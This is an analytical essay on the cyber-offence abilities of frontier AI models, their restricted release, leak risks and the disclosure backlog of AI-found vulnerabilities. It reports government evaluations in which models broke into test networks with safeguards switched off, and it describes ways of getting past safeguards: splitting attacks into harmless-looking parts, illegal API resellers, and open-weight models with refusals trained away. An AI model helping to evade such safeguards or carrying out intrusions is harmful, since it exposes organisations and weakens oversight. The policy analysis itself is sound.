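Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, reports that Anthropic at first considered Mythos too dangerous to release. Fable 5, the model it later released to the public, didn't provide Mythos's hacking ability, at least not directly. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) says that Fable 5 passed requests about cybersecurity to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic sold approved users a version of Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, called Mythos 5. So the list of approved users kept the public from using this class of model for nine weeks, and after that, keeping its hacking ability from the public depended on the safeguards.

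OpenAI was not far behind. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models, built a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second. The institute concluded that recent gains were not limited to one family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. GPT-5.5 and an early version of Mythos Preview each succeeded in three of ten attempts, and a later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six (Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*). With so few attempts, the difference between three and six could be luck.

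A broader comparison does show a gap. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (11 June 2026) combined about 15 tests of hacking ability, most of which measure how well a model writes exploits. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval three to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (one to five months). This puts OpenAI roughly four months behind Anthropic at the time. As a rough forecast, a typical leading model would match Mythos Preview in early November 2026, with a range of July 2026 to May 2027.

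By December at least one rival had very probably gone further. The AI Security Institute had spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder test network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

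The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because the network had no active defenders and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. The institute also switched off the models' safeguards, so a member of the public could not simply have repeated the test. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers only OpenAI's models, so the comparison with Mythos Preview is indirect. But the security company Irregular also found a large jump within OpenAI's own models in separate tests. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 hard challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

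When Anthropic expanded Glasswing in June, it predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos within six to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. OpenAI had one before that period began. It is still unclear whether many companies will have one by June 2027.

Open-weight models matter most for criminals, because anyone can download one and train away its refusals. If open-weight models trail the leading models in hacking by six months, one would have matched Mythos Preview in early October 2026, and if they trail by a year, one will in April 2027. The lag may be shorter for some hacking tasks than for others. In Epoch AI's tests, the open-weight GLM 5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working exploits, but the fixes revealed where the flaws were. The security startup AISLE says small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate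 Mythos Preview, but recognising a flaw in code that somebody has picked out is easier than finding it among millions of lines.

Criminals are already using such models. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It attributed this largely to hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell access to other companies' AI models. But none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new. They seem to be using AI to do familiar things faster, and the NCSC's account contains no sign that criminals have an open-weight model that finds zero-days as Mythos Preview does.

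### Where the comparison with exploit kits breaks down

The developer of a hosted model can read the requests people send it, whereas Trenchant never had a record of what the buyers did with its stolen exploits. OpenAI makes GPT-6 Astra refuse more kinds of hacking request from accounts it considers high-risk. It has also made its safeguards better at connecting what a user does in separate conversations, which should help against people who split an attack into parts that look harmless on their own.

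Such records are useful only if the developer spots the problem in them. The group that got into Mythos Preview in April still had access two weeks later, when a news report exposed it. The illegal resellers make monitoring harder because the person who opened the account is not the one sending the requests. Reselling access to a public model breaks no restriction, but these resellers could easily start selling logins for restricted models too, which would give them much the same role as exploit brokers.

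The most important difference between a hosted AI model and a hacking tool is that the developer can withdraw the model. This makes leaked access easier to deal with than a copied exploit, but it does not help once someone else has the weights.

The size of a large model's weights makes them somewhat harder to steal, and size may also have protected the CIA's Gold folder. But the CIA's task force thought the thief might have taken as much as 34 terabytes in all, so an insider with enough time could probably take a large model's weights unless other controls prevented it.

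### Where it holds

Restricted models, like restricted exploits, are exposed to trusted insiders. Workers at both the NSA and Trenchant took secrets home, and the April incident involved a contractor's access. Developers also share their models with more organisations than a careful agency would share an exploit with. Trenchant's customers are intelligence agencies in five countries, while Glasswing's newer members alone come from more than 15. Techzine, citing the Financial Times, reported that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also have access.

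There are also many possible buyers. Operation Zero publicly offered up to $20 million for exploits against mobile phones. A model that can write many exploits should be worth more than that to the same customers, and intelligence agencies might try to steal it without paying anyone. But if rivals will offer something similar within eight months, a buyer can wait, and stolen weights lose much of their value in that time, whereas a stolen zero-day can stay valuable for years.

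A leaked model is worse than a leaked kit in one respect, because no software update can disable it. Fixing every flaw the model has found so far would not reduce its ability to search for more.

Fixing flaws still reduces what a particular model can find. Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview examined curl, a widely used data-transfer library that many people and AI tools had already checked. The model reported five problems, only one of which was a vulnerability, and its severity was low. A thief with Mythos Preview would have little to gain if all software were in that condition, but few programs have been audited as thoroughly as curl. A stronger model may also find flaws in curl that Mythos Preview missed.

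### Whether there was much to restrict

Some critics think attackers lost little when Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier calls Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and denies that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models. Steven Swift of the security firm Suzu Labs said that Anthropic has a reputation for exaggerating what its models can do, particularly in finding new flaws (eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Signals Potential AI-Driven Shift in Cybersecurity*). These claims are not directly about the restriction, but if they are right, it was largely futile because attackers could get the same help from other models.

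Epoch AI's review supports the claim that older models can match Mythos Preview at finding flaws, but not at exploiting them. In April, 21 notable organisations that use Mythos Preview published 142% more serious vulnerabilities than the 2025 level, and in May they published 262% more. The increase could reflect a much better model or simply more use, since Anthropic was giving its partners up to $100 million of free use. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had spent as much on running them. The maintainer of curl saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was notably better than the tools the project had used before.

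Epoch AI calls Mythos Preview a major advance in writing exploits, and Anthropic found in its own tests that the model could often take control of a program in cases where earlier models rarely could. An attacker has to find a flaw and then write an exploit for it. In April 2026, an attacker with only public models could probably have found many flaws but would have struggled more to turn them into working attacks. The restriction therefore withheld something useful, but the seven-month lead suggests that its benefit lasted months rather than years.

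David Lindner, a security officer, doubted restriction for a different reason: he considered a leak nearly inevitable. Even if he is right, restriction may still be useful. A group of enthusiasts with a borrowed login is much less dangerous than access for every criminal, and if a model leaks after six months, defenders have still had that time to prepare.

### What defenders did with the time

Anthropic says that Glasswing gives the most important defenders "an asymmetric advantage" before similar models become common. Rob Babb of the security company Seemplicity told eSecurity Planet he hoped the programme would remove the easier flaws at the largest organisations before attackers got competing models. This head start is the strongest argument for restriction, but its value depends on how many flaws defenders fix.

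On 6 October Anthropic reported that Glasswing's partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Anthropic's own scans of open-source software had found another 5,500. More than 33,000 of the total were rated high or critical in severity. Anthropic thought the true impact was at least five times higher, because only some partners had answered its survey.

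Companies that check their own code can fix it quickly. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. Business customers fixed over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy, so part of the improvement in defence didn't depend on restricted access.

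Open-source software has done much worse, and Anthropic publishes running totals for it. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to an open-source security mailing list, recorded the first set. The November figures are from Anthropic (2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
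| Fixed, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws fixed doubled from 6% to 12%, but the backlog tripled. Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week and maintainers fixed about 23. The backlog figure overstates the number of unfixed flaws, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, and some maintainers may have fixed flaws without telling anyone. Even so, fixing flaws is now slower than finding them. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and by May some had asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

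The security company VulnCheck has been the most persistent critic of these numbers. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings, compared with 629 on Anthropic's dashboard. Between early September and early November, the dashboard's total rose by 208, from 421 to 629, while the ledger's rose by 15. Anthropic updates the ledger infrequently and in bulk, which may explain some of the gap, but outsiders can't confirm the higher number from the individual entries. Both totals are small compared with the 37,966 possible flaws that Anthropic's models had found in open-source code.

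The findings may also be less serious than they sound. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that, of the flaws rated by both Claude and the software's maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. By November, VulnCheck had traced the discovery of 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. VulnCheck treats this as a sign that the flaws are of little use to attackers, but it could also mean that defenders used their head start to fix the flaws before anyone exploited them.

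The programme has also created a new kind of secret archive, a list of flaws that have been found but not yet reported. Outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 of the open-source flaws by 2 November, and Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of those. Some of the rest may be duplicates or already fixed, but Anthropic acknowledges that many are real and that it lacks the capacity to report them. Anyone who stole the list could have a large supply of zero-days without the model. Unlike the NSA with EternalBlue, Anthropic intends to get these flaws fixed, but until they are, a theft would pose a similar danger.

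Nine weeks gave software makers little time to fix flaws. Under the usual convention, which Anthropic follows, a maker has 90 days to fix a flaw before the finder publishes it. A maker that learned of a flaw on 7 April could keep to that schedule and still have no fix ready when Fable 5 came out on 9 June. Anthropic says that maintainers take two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview, but people then have to install the fix. The safeguards on Fable 5 have extended the head start beyond nine weeks, but nobody can say exactly by how much.

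The wider evidence is mixed. In November the NCSC's chief, Richard Horne, said that Linux kernel developers had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month (Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. This could mean that defenders are ahead, but attackers may only be slower to adopt the new models. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects attackers to benefit more for now, because defenders can't yet use AI as freely (Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

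On balance, the restriction gave a useful head start to large companies that could fix their own software, but it did much less for open-source projects and everyone who depends on them.

### Who gets the head start

A restriction that works also gives power to whoever grants access, which is why Axios called Anthropic and OpenAI cybersecurity's kingmakers. A hospital outside the programme has to hope that its suppliers have access.

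Giving more organisations access to a model spreads the benefit but increases the risk of a leak. A developer can ease this conflict by giving many people help with defence and far fewer help with attacks. Anthropic's October test ran Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 hacking tasks. The safeguards blocked all 50 for ordinary users and 46 for users with Defense Access, the lowest approved tier. They blocked none for users with Red Team Access, and the model completed 34 of the tasks for them.

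Barring a model from writing exploits makes defenders' work harder, because a working exploit is often the best proof that a flaw is real. Epoch AI thinks that Mythos Preview raises fewer false alarms partly because it can test its findings by exploiting them. Defenders using a model that can't write exploits will have to check more of its reports by hand, and this checking is already one cause of delayed fixes in open-source software.
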